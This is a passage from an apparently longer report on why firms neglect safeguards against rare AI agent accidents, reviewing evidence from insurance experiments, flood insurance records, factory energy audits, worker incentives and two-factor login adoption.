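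Comparisons within one company are especially useful for testing these theories because they hold staff and habits roughly constant. A company that backs up its own code every night but lets its agents move freely through clients' systems is probably following its incentives. Grigorev's accident suggests a different cause, because he endangered his own business for a small monthly saving.

Both causes can also operate in the same firm, and then a remedy for one may appear to fail. Suppose the invented firm bears 25% of the loss and believes that p is 0.1% when it is 0.5%. It values the safeguard at $250,000. If someone corrects its estimate of p, the value rises to $1.25 million, and the firm still refuses to pay $1.5 million. If a court instead makes it liable for the whole loss, the value rises only to $1.0 million. The firm buys the safeguard only after both changes, when it values it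 at $5 million.

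## Experiments on rare losses and near misses

Laboratory experiments can separate mistakes from responses to incentives more cleanly than most field data. A participant who plays for cash bears any loss in full, faces no risk from other people's carelessness and has no competitors, so theories that depend on other people's losses or behavior can't explain a refusal to buy protection. The experimenter also sets the probability of a loss and the price of protection, which nobody can do for AI accidents.

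### Insurance against likely and unlikely losses

Paul Slovic and four colleagues started a long debate with *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). They asked people to imagine drawing from urns of 1,000 balls, where they would lose points if they drew a blue ball. One urn had a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, while another had 250 blue balls with a loss of 4 points each. For every urn, the insurance premium was 1 point, equal to the expected loss. People bought more insurance as the losses became more likely and smaller.

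The same researchers found this pattern in a farm management game with losses in dollars. Players could pay $500 to insure against each of five hazards, all with an expected loss of $495. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500 and with it the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. The researchers suggested that people may ignore probabilities below a threshold, or that each further dollar of loss may hurt less than the one before.

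Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000), gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of choices, again with equal expected losses, and found the opposite.

| Chance of loss | Insured in the farm game | Insured in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 60% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
| 10% | 49% | 37% |
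| 25% | 73% | 28% |

Theil attributed the results of the 1977 urn game to its format. His own questions stated losses in money and gave probabilities as losses per thousand, as insurers often do. He pooled the answers of 491 people from three studies and found that choices varied with the format of the losses and the probabilities, but not with whether the questions came in a group or singly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only the 1977 game used points and only the Vienna study avoided urns, so the effects of format can't be separated from other differences between the studies. The farm game used dollars and still produced the original pattern.

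The researchers also told players in the urn game to finish with as few negative points as possible. Skipping insurance gives a better result than buying it 999 times in 1,000 on the rarest urn, but only 750 times in 1,000 on the 25% urn. A player trying to win would therefore insure against the likely losses. This strategy didn't raise the average loss, because every premium equaled the expected loss, and players risked only points.

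The 1977 pattern also reversed when participants had real money at stake. They earned $60 in a general-knowledge quiz and then made 18 insurance choices, one of which counted. They bought more insurance against the less likely losses when the expected loss and the markup on the premium were held constant. This result deserves more weight than those from the imaginary urns because participants could lose money they had earned. It suggests that a low probability alone doesn't make most people refuse protection, so something else probably contributes when people go unprotected in ordinary life.

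The average bid can also be misleading when buyers fall into two very different groups. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid for insurance and found that average bids stayed close to the expected loss until the probability of a loss fell to 1%, when some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss. In a second experiment, with a loss of $40 and an expected loss of 40 cents, the split lasted through 50 rounds. If 40% of buyers bid nothing and the rest bid twice the expected loss, the average bid is 20% above the expected loss. A slightly different mix of people could bring the average below it, which may partly explain why these experiments disagree.

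The same split appeared in the large-stakes experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, where many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more, which fits poorly with the idea that firms neglect AI safeguards because the odds are unclear.

Evidence for a general threshold rule is thin. *Black Swan Protection* (Ozdemir and Morone, 2012) found that most participants disliked risk and had no particular threshold. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, a web experiment about hurricanes, 63% of participants made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, though some may have been following other rules that led to the same choices. The threshold rule seems to describe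 only some people, but that could still matter a great deal in a company where several people must approve a purchase. If three in ten managers treat a 0.5% risk as zero and a safeguard needs three approvals, all three will take the risk seriously only about a third of the time.

### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, people read the probability before they chose. Outside the laboratory, people often have only their own experience to rely on. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), give the example of someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive.

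They tested the difference with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of the options. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and clicked them as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice for real money. One of the six problems resembles a decision about protection. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

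Most of the students who clicked buttons stopped too early. They typically drew about seven times from each button, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an event with a 10% probability. All twelve students who saw the large loss less often than its true rate took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least that often. Recent draws also had more influence. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Because rare events are seldom among the most recent draws, even people who have seen them give them too little weight.

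The average gap is smaller than this example suggests. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 datasets on choices from experience with 48 on choices from description. The two kinds of choice differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, as when someone considers buying protection, and almost zero when both were risky. In 36% of the trials where people could sample freely, at least one possible outcome never came up.

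Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a bias. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount Fox and Hadar's 2006 argument that the gap comes from sampling error. Someone who has never seen a loss and has no other information can reasonably act as if it were very unlikely. Barron and Ursino replied that sampling error doesn't explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained when the researchers removed nearly all the sampling error, which partly supports both sides. The dispute affects the remedy for AI. A published accident rate should help if staff only lack information, but if they also discount old events, someone will have to keep reminding them.

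People who run AI systems every day are in much the same position as the students with the buttons. They watch thousands of tasks finish safely, and nobody can tell them the odds of a disaster. Suppose 1,000 engineers each watch a different system for five years, and each system has a 0.5% yearly chance of a serious accident. About 975 of them will see no accident. The other 25 or so will see at least one, and if they relied on that experience alone, they would put the risk at about 20% a year, forty times its true level. Staff at most firms would therefore think the precautions are excessive, while staff at a few would be alarmed. Engineers also read about accidents elsewhere, so they know more than the students did, but they can't learn from a news story how many similar systems ran without trouble.

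Daily work can also teach people to drop precautions they already take. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), pointed out that every safe trip rewards a driver who skipped the seat belt and punishes one who put up with the discomfort of wearing one. An engineer who approves an agent's plan without reading it saves a few minutes, and nearly always nothing goes wrong. In laboratory experiments, people who choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to start with the certain loss but come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

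### Describing the same risk over a longer period

If people dismiss a risk because its probability is small, one simple response is to give them the equally accurate but larger probability over many exposures. Slovic and colleagues estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or roughly fifty years of driving, the chances are about 1% for death and 33% for disabling injury.

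The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, while only about 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change what they did. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. But the researchers also told the lifetime group that wearing belts was "quite important" and the single-trip group that it was "just not necessary", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice. It also measured intentions rather than behavior.

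*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports a much better test, with six web experiments and more than 9,000 participants. In the first, people had $95 and could give up $0.45 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. Some read that the chance was 1% per play, and others that it was 26% over 30 plays. Later experiments framed this kind of choice as a decision about flood insurance.

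| Experiment | Paid for protection after reading the one-period chance | Increase with the 30-period chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried forward | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, people in flood-prone counties | 72% | 5.7 points |

These figures are for the first round. The increase lasted through 15 rounds of choices with feedback, so experience did not soon make people forget the number. The main exception was in the flood-prone counties, where the increase disappeared in the round just after a flood. In a comparison of several periods, the five-year figure raised purchases by 14 points, nearly as much as the figures for 10, 30 and 200 years, which raised them by 16 or 17. Some people who had read the five-year figure stopped insuring after the fifth round, apparently because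 they thought the danger had passed.

It is less clear whether the longer period improves decisions or only increases purchases. People in flood-prone counties who saw both the yearly and the 30-year chance of a flood bought less insurance than those who saw only the 30-year chance, but more than those who saw only the yearly one. Some of the original effect therefore came from people who misread the larger number. In another experiment, people saw the same total probability over either 10 or 200 years. The yearly risk was many times smaller in the 200-year version, yet purchases fell by only about 10 points. A vendor could exploit this to sell a useless safeguard.

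The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Kunreuther and Meyer recommend stretching the period and give the example that a yearly risk of 1 in 100 becomes a chance of "greater than 1-in-4" over 25 years. The correct figure is 22%. For a yearly probability of 0.5%, the calculation is

1 − 0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.118

or about 12%. A five-year period gives only 2.5%, so a firm would need the ten-year figure of about 5% to match the five-year figure that worked for floods.

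Few AI systems will run unchanged for 25 years, so a manager could fairly object that the 12% doesn't apply to any system the company owns. A large company can better justify the same number by counting systems instead of years. If it runs 25 systems, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a serious accident this year, the chance of at least one such accident this year is also about 12%. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test groups of systems, so it is a guess that managers would respond to this figure as people responded to the longer periods.

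### What people learn from a near miss

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they could provide some of the evidence that is missing for rare accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define them as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk the statistics imply, since a manager can know that the calculated risk is unchanged and still worry less. In their second experiment, according to the online supplement, they gave all participants the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses, so any difference between the groups' decisions would have come from that paragraph.

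Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later reported direct evidence that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, in an abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted (Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). According to their title, near misses can "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions, so the way people interpret the event matters.

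A near miss should usually make a firm more worried. The invented firm from earlier thought there was a 90% chance that p was 0.05% and a 10% chance that it was 0.5%. Given those beliefs, buying the safeguard immediately lost $0.55 million on average. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as accidents, and the firm has a near miss this year.

- Probability of a near miss if p is 0.5%: 5%
- Probability of a near miss if p is 0.05%: 0.5%
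- New probability that p is 0.5%: (0.1 × 5%) / (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%) ≈ 53%
- Value of buying at once: 0.53 × $5 million + 0.47 × $0.5 million − $1.5 million ≈ $1.4 million

The firm should now buy the safeguard without paying for further study. If its managers record the year as accident-free, they will keep their estimate at about 10% and still not buy it.

The calculation assumes that luck prevented the accident. If a tested rollback restored the files, the event is partly good news because it shows that the safeguard works. PocketOS got its data back through its cloud provider, so a manager who remembers only the recovery would draw the wrong lesson. A firm with poor logs might not know that it had a near miss.

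People do not always become complacent after a near miss. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes the evidence on disasters as mixed and says that the nature of the near miss is important. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. They found no sign that the first warning had made people ignore the second. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that large American airlines do learn from close calls, but warns that they may take averted collisions as proof that their safety systems are good enough. Tinsley has since written that organizations sometimes fail to learn because of poor leadership, but that more basic psychological causes also contribute.

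### Students, small sums and professionals

Many of these participants were students, and hardly any could lose much. In the Technion experiment, the 32-point loss was worth 64 cents. Chaudhry and colleagues offered larger sums but paid only one participant in a hundred, so the $0.45 premium cost less than half a cent on average. Small stakes probably matter less for the effect of experience, since Wulff and colleagues found that the gap was about the same whether or not people were paid for their choices. Small stakes matter more for insurance, because a loss of $45 can't ruin anyone and avoiding ruin is the main reason to insure against a disaster.

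Experts may not be much better than students at judging what could go wrong. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes an experiment in which people rated how completely a diagram listed the reasons a car might fail to start. They rated it about as complete when half of the causes were missing. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience were nearly as insensitive to the missing causes as everyone else. An engineer who makes the same mistake about a list of AI failures will undervalue a general-purpose safeguard that also helps with failures missing from the list. But the mechanics had no budget to defend or boss to answer to when they judged the diagram, so the experiment doesn't show what a company's engineers would buy.

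Laboratory experiments also require every participant to decide whether to buy protection, and show them the price and the probability of a loss. When Chaudhry and colleagues told people only that the risk was 1% per period, between 56% and 72% of them paid to avoid it in the first round. A company's managers can go for years without anyone asking them to make that decision, which may be an important difference.

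## Household records on insurance and protection against disaster

Homeowners on a floodplain risk far more money than participants in laboratory experiments, and no experimenter makes them decide. American records of their choices are unusually complete because the federal National Flood Insurance Program has provided nearly all of the country's flood insurance since 1968. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners who want coverage must buy a separate policy and renew it every year.

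Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cite estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, calculated that in more than half of US counties, including some that had flooded at least eight times since 2000, fewer than 1% of homes had a flood policy in 2008. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, 40% of New Orleans residents had flood insurance.

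Low take-up doesn't prove that people are making a mistake, because some houses stand on high ground and some policies may cost more than they are worth. Researchers can learn more when people's sense of the risk changes but the price does not, or when they can compare a policy's price with its average payout.

### After a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities across the United States from 1980 to 2007 and compared flood insurance purchases before and after large floods. The year a flood hits a given town is close to random, and a flood doesn't change premiums, which the program sets by national flood zone. A jump in purchases after a flood therefore can't come from a better price and probably comes from a change in what people believe or notice.

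Insurance take-up was flat before a flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level. At that peak, a town where 20% of homes had been insured would reach only about 22%. Take-up then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Take-up rose as much after less costly floods as after more costly ones, which suggests that people changed their estimate of how often floods happen rather than how much damage they do.

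Most towns had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have taught residents little. Suppose a town has flooded in 5 of the past 50 years, at fairly even intervals, and now floods again. Someone who counts every year equally would raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 10% to 6/51, or about 12%. Someone who gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it would raise the same estimate to about 19%. When Gallagher simulated both kinds of learning, equal weighting couldn't match both the size of the jump in insurance take-up and the speed of its decline, and the versions that fitted best always gave less weight to older floods.

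The arrival of new residents, rather than forgetting, may explain why insurance take-up falls in the years after a flood. About 5.5% of a typical county's residents arrive each year, and they may know nothing about earlier floods. When Gallagher assumed that residents knew only about floods since their arrival, a model with no forgetting could also match the data. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Take-up fell faster in growing communities, but it did not rise more after floods in counties with many newcomers.

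Communities that were not flooded also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with one that was. Their take-up rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in the flooded communities. Television markets can stretch for hundreds of miles, so Gallagher could separate the effect of news from the effect of distance. After accounting for television, distance from the flood made little difference except in the nearest county. People whose own county had tended to flood in the same years as the flooded one reacted no more strongly than others, although the flood should have been better evidence of their own risk. Viewers seem to have responded more to the coverage itself than to what it implied about their own houses, and Gallagher warns that some may have bought too much insurance at first.

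### How soon people drop their policies

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues tracked every new policy in the program from 2001 to 2009 to see how long people kept their insurance. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. The median policy lasted two to four years. Of the 1.3 million policies that began in 2006, the year after Katrina, fewer than half remained three years later.

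Some of these people had moved, which ends a policy. But fewer than one in six Americans had changed homes in the previous year, and the median stay in a home was five to six years, so moving explains only part of the decline. People in high-risk zones kept their policies no longer than people elsewhere, even though many people in those zones had mortgages that required insurance. Buyers who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those who made none, but buyers with very large claims dropped theirs sooner, perhaps because they had left ruined houses.

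Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports that close to 30% of single-family policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because a count on a single date includes a disproportionate number of long-lasting policies. Suppose ten new people buy insurance every year, nine keep it for one year, and the tenth keeps it for nine. Long-term holders are then a tenth of buyers but have half of the policies in force at any time.

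### Whether the price explains it

Many homeowners go without disaster insurance even when it is a good deal. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, studied policies, claims and housing records from 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states between 2001 and 2017. In high-risk zones, premiums were about two thirds of expected payouts, yet more than 40% of homeowners had no policy. Anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay at least the expected payout.

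This comparison would be weak evidence if uninsured homeowners were the least likely to suffer damage, because the average payout would then overstate what a policy was worth to them. Starting in 2013, Congress raised premiums on older houses but not on newer, elevated ones, which made it possible to test this. Each extra dollar of premium per $1,000 of coverage reduced the chance that a homeowner had insurance by 2.7 percentage points. If the homeowners who dropped their insurance had been at lower risk, the average payout to those who kept it would have risen. Wagner found no such rise and concluded that only about half of homeowners in high-risk zones would pay as much for a policy as it would pay them on average.

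The size of the bargain depends heavily on Hurricane Katrina. Without it, premiums and payouts were about equal, and the gap between what uninsured people would pay and what they could expect to receive shrinks by about 45%. Cautious homeowners should still buy insurance at a fair price, so it remains puzzling, though less so, that many don't. The data cover more than 70 million insurance contracts, but one hurricane damages thousands of houses at once, so 17 years is a short time to measure the risk of rare floods.

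Researchers also disagree about who goes without insurance. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) studied homeowners who were not required to buy it and found strong evidence that those at higher risk were more likely to buy it. Where that is true, the uninsured have less to gain from a policy, and fewer of them are making a mistake by going without one.

Wagner also examined several reasons why sensible people might value a policy at less than its expected payout.

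| Possible reason | Evidence | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid takes the place of insurance | The average federal grant is about $4,500, less than 10% of the average insurance payout | Less than 15% |
| Without insurance, owners would prevent some of the damage | Wagner's extreme case assumes they would raise the whole house | At most 25% |
| Owners could abandon the house and its mortgage | Hurricanes raise the chance of foreclosure by only 1.6 percentage points | Probably little |
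| Owners can't afford the premium | Premiums are about 1% of median household income, and purchases rise after floods | Probably little |
| Buying a policy is a nuisance | Many people drop a policy after they have done the paperwork | Probably little |

Aid would have to average about $54,000 per household to explain the whole gap, well above the $33,000 limit on these grants. Although Congress approved $88.4 billion in relief after Katrina, more than insurers and the flood program together paid in claims, that money also had to cover the emergency response and rebuilding. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* warns that households may wrongly expect enough help from the government, which would be a mistake about aid rather than about flood risk. But in a survey that Wagner cites, homeowners expected about as much aid as people receive.

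The second explanation in the table also has evidence against it. Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) reports that in New York City, 42% of people with flood insurance had taken long-term protective measures, such as raising their electrical equipment, compared with 30% of those without it. This may be because careful people do both, but if insurance usually replaced precautions, one would expect insured people to take fewer of them.

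Michel-Kerjan and colleagues take tight budgets more seriously than Wagner does. A family that lives from paycheck to paycheck may have to choose between flood insurance and replacing bald tires, and such families don't show up in average coastal incomes. Paperwork is also a more plausible obstacle than it seems. A flood policy lapses unless its owner renews it, so someone who puts off paying the bill can lose coverage without deciding to cancel.

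Wagner did not estimate the effect of distrust of insurers. The federal government backs the policies, so homeowners have little reason to fear that the insurer will go bankrupt, and coverage was high enough for 93% of claims. Homeowners may still expect disputes over what the policy covers, and nobody knows how much of the gap that explains.

This leaves misjudged risk as a likely cause, and surveys support it. About 40% of people in high-risk zones said they were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, and 60–70% of coastal homeowners put their risk below official model estimates. But Wagner reaches this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, and some homeowners may instead know the risk but give too little weight to distant losses, or never think about insurance.

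Households' reaction to prices also suggests that few compare cost with benefit closely. In Wagner's data, a 10% price cut would raise the number of policies by only about 2.5%. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance*, which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found a weak response to price. By contrast, *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that when premiums rose for a heavily subsidized group of homeowners, about a quarter canceled, even though their insurance still cost less than a fair rate. The cancellations closely followed periods of bad press about the increase, so the coverage may have mattered as much as the higher price.

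People who do buy flood insurance tend to buy a lot of it. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, examined the contracts of more than 100,000 households. The households chose low deductibles (the part of a loss they pay themselves) and high coverage limits, although standard theory predicts the opposite. This pattern resembles laboratory results in which some people would pay nothing for protection and others would pay far more than the expected loss. Neglect of flood risk seems to affect whether people buy insurance much more than how much they buy.

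### From households to companies

Household records can't establish the claim by Chaudhry and colleagues that companies, like individuals, often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. An uninsured homeowner bears most of the damage to the house, so going without fairly priced insurance is evidence of error. Going without protection is weaker evidence of error for a company that can leave others to bear most of a loss. The flood records show that error can lead people to seriously neglect protection even when they have good reason to want it, but not how often this happens in companies.

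Large companies also differ from households in how much they can afford to lose. A flood can destroy most of a family's wealth, while a large company can survive many $200,000 losses. Such a company could reasonably refuse fairly priced insurance, which would only protect it from swings it can absorb. That reason wouldn't justify refusing a safeguard that saved it more than it cost.

Flood insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it, so raising a house is a closer parallel to access control or rollback. By Wagner's rough estimate, a higher foundation costs about $5,000 during construction and pays for itself after two shallow floods. Raising a finished house costs $15,000 to $150,000 and takes at least five such floods to pay off. Very few owners do it, and many of those who don't are probably right. A company that never narrowed an agent's permissions may face a similar problem if dozens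 of other systems now rely on them, and its refusal to change them now would be weak evidence of neglect. Its decisions when it first set up the agent are a better basis for judging it.

The rise and fade in insurance after a flood is probably the household finding that applies best to companies, because engineers also change jobs and forget. If turnover is the main cause, giving new staff a written account of past accidents should slow the decline. Whatever the cause, safeguards that someone must keep renewing should lapse first. Practice restores, like flood policies, stop when nobody arranges the next one, while a restriction on an agent's credentials stays until someone removes it. Gallagher's television result also suggests that a famous AI accident would prompt companies to act whether or not their own systems had the same weakness.

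Homeowners also had much better information than AI companies do. Towns must display official flood maps, and buying a home in a high-risk zone requires flood zone documents, as Gallagher notes. Many of the maps are years out of date, but they give homeowners a rough idea of the risk for free, and many still go uninsured. If the difficulty of finding out the probability were the main obstacle to buying insurance, the maps should have removed much of it. Publishing accident rates for AI systems would help companies that want to do the calculation, but the flood records suggest that many others would not use the figures.

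## Studies of firms that pass up cheap improvements

Since 1976 a federal program has sent teams of engineering professors and students to small American factories, at no charge, to review their equipment and energy bills. The teams give managers a list of projects with the estimated cost and yearly saving of each. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, studied about 39,000 of these recommendations, made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000.

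The savings from these projects are more regular and predictable than the benefits of preventing AI accidents. A more efficient motor lowers the energy bill every month, so a manager who turns it down isn't neglecting a small probability. If companies often refuse such savings, theories about rare disasters can explain only part of their behavior.

### Energy projects that repay their cost in a year

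The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to save $5,600 a year. Plants carried out 53% of the projects. Even when a project would repay its cost in about nine days, roughly a third of plants declined.

Anderson and Newell estimated the longest payback period each plant would accept by comparing the projects it accepted with those it refused. The median cutoff was 1.2 years, and 79% of plants had a cutoff below two years. For equipment that lasts ten years, a 1.2-year cutoff means requiring a return of about 80% a year. The invented firm's $1.5 million safeguard takes three years to pay for itself, so most of these plants would reject it even if they believed the estimates. A plant with the median cutoff would pay at most $0.6 million for it.

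Managers are open about these cutoffs. In a follow-up survey of audited plants, 85% called any payback longer than two years unattractive, and firms apply similar rules to investments unrelated to energy. This looks like the short horizon that Kunreuther and Heal describe, but here it is company policy. The same rule that stops a company from replacing its boilers could also lead it to reject a safety team's proposal for rollback.

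Firms also gave too much weight to upfront cost relative to yearly savings. A 10% rise in a project's cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% rise in its yearly savings raised the chance by only 0.6. One reason may be that projects above about $10,000 often need approval from the people who control the capital budget, while a plant manager can pay for smaller ones from the maintenance budget.

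From 1991 the audit teams also recorded why plants had turned projects down. The most common reason, given for 27% of the roughly 12,000 refusals with a reason, was that the plant was still considering the project. Another 5% of the projects were "to be implemented later". The teams usually called six to nine months after the visit, so these plants had had time to decide. O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinators would give the same answers, but so would managers who wanted to refuse politely. High initial cost, lack of staff and lack of cash each accounted for about 7% of the reasons, an unsuitable return for 5%, and bureaucratic restrictions for only 2%.

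### What the auditors may have left out

Anderson and Newell take seriously the possibility that managers who refuse a project know about costs the auditors missed. New equipment can stop production while workers install it, take up scarce staff time, or spoil the product if it goes wrong. The auditors may also have overestimated the savings. In earlier studies, utilities' energy programs delivered 50–80% of the predicted savings, and home insulation returned about 10% a year where engineers typically estimated 50% or more.

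The average refused project cost about $10,200 and promised savings of $6,400 a year. If the equipment lasted ten years and the firm discounted future savings by 10% a year, they would be worth about $39,000. Hidden costs would then have to reach $29,000, nearly three times the stated price, to justify refusal. If the true savings were only half the estimate, hidden costs of about $9,500 would be enough. The average plant sold roughly $80,000 of goods a day, so a short stoppage could cost that much.

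Many refusals were therefore probably sensible, particularly where a project disrupted production. Plants adopted only half of the proposed changes to maintenance and scheduling, although these were the cheapest kind of project, at $2,600 on average, and repaid their cost in less than a year. Anderson and Newell suspect that some required temporary shutdowns. Plants also refused 49% of changes to lighting, ventilation and other parts of buildings, and disruption explains those refusals less well because such changes seldom stop a production line.

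AI safeguards differ in the same way. Moving every agent to a new permission system could interrupt a lot of work, so a manager may have good reason to resist. It is harder to think of a hidden drawback that would justify refusing to keep a second copy of a small database.

### Workers who lose when the company gains

An owner can also miss a cost because an employee bears it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized experiment among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers there cut the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a traditional ball from sheets of artificial leather (NBER, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology*, 2015). The researchers invented a way of cutting that wasted less material and gave it to a random group of firms. Nearly all of the firms stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using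 it. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* reports that firm size, football quality, and the ability of managers and workers did not explain which firms adopted it.

The researchers attributed the low adoption to the way firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers typically earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing when the firm saved material. The new technique slowed them down, at least at first, and they feared their earnings would fall. Some misled the owners about how well the technique worked.

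Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment among firms that already had the technique. They offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings to show the owner that they could use it. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly raised adoption. Part of the effect may have come from owners seeing the technique used properly, perhaps for the first time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the money. Either way, a problem between owners and their staff had been holding back adoption.

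Engineers can be in the same position as the cutters. Suppose new access rules take each of 200 engineers twenty minutes a week. That is 16 hours a year each, or $320,000 a year for the company if an hour costs $100. If the rules reduce expected losses by $500,000 a year, the company gains $180,000 a year. The engineers receive none of this gain, and any whose bonus depends on finishing new features will be worse off. Managers will also ask these engineers whether the rules are worth keeping. Their answers can be sincere and still misleading, because someone who has spent a morning waiting for permission to read a file will think the system is a nuisance.

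To an outsider, a company that abandoned these rules would seem to be making a mistake, since it would be giving up money. Better information about accident rates might not help if engineers' incentives stayed the same, and greater liability might not help if it affected only the board. The football experiment suggests that the company should treat adopting a safeguard as part of an engineer's job and reward it. But cutting leather is a simple task, and an owner can watch it and see how much material is left over. Executives may find it much harder to tell whether an engineer has restricted an agent's credentials sensibly.

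### A second proof of identity at login

Multi-factor authentication is a form of access control that requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. It costs little to buy, and there are good recent figures on how many firms use it. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

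| Measure | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Monitoring of users or systems | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Checks on suppliers' security | 16% | 31% | 51% |

Of businesses with fewer than ten staff, 43% used two-factor login. A business counted as a user if it required a second proof for any of its applications, so these rates are generous. Use among all businesses rose from 40% the year before, though some of the increase may have come from software providers enrolling customers automatically.

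*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) examines business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity. It estimates that requiring a second proof of identity reduced the risk of account theft by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. The true effect could be smaller, because Microsoft sells the service and the companies that turn on the extra step may be more careful in other ways, but even a 90% reduction would be large for a step that takes a few seconds.

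Yet a small business that goes without the extra step may not be making a mistake. Of the British businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, at least half put the cost of the most disruptive one at nothing, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. If the extra step took each person in a ten-person firm a minute every working day, at £20 an hour, it would cost the firm about £770 a year. It would then be worthwhile only if it prevented an account theft costing £4,000 about every five years, or one costing £100,000 about every 130 years. The decision depends on rare, very large losses, which DSIT warns that a survey of this size measures badly.

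Large companies have less excuse for lacking two-factor login, since they usually employ people to manage logins and have much more that attackers could steal. But the survey included only 155 large businesses, so the tenth that lacked it is about 15 firms.

Outside pressure seems to explain some adoption of basic security. In interviews for the survey, some organizations said they wanted a government-backed security certificate because clients asked for it or because insurance would cost too much without it. Government guidance had less effect. Of the businesses that remembered seeing it, 38% changed something and 46% did nothing. Few firms checked their suppliers' security. This fits the theory of interdependent security, because a firm has less reason to spend money protecting its customers if it doesn't expect them to check.

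### Checklists that exist on paper

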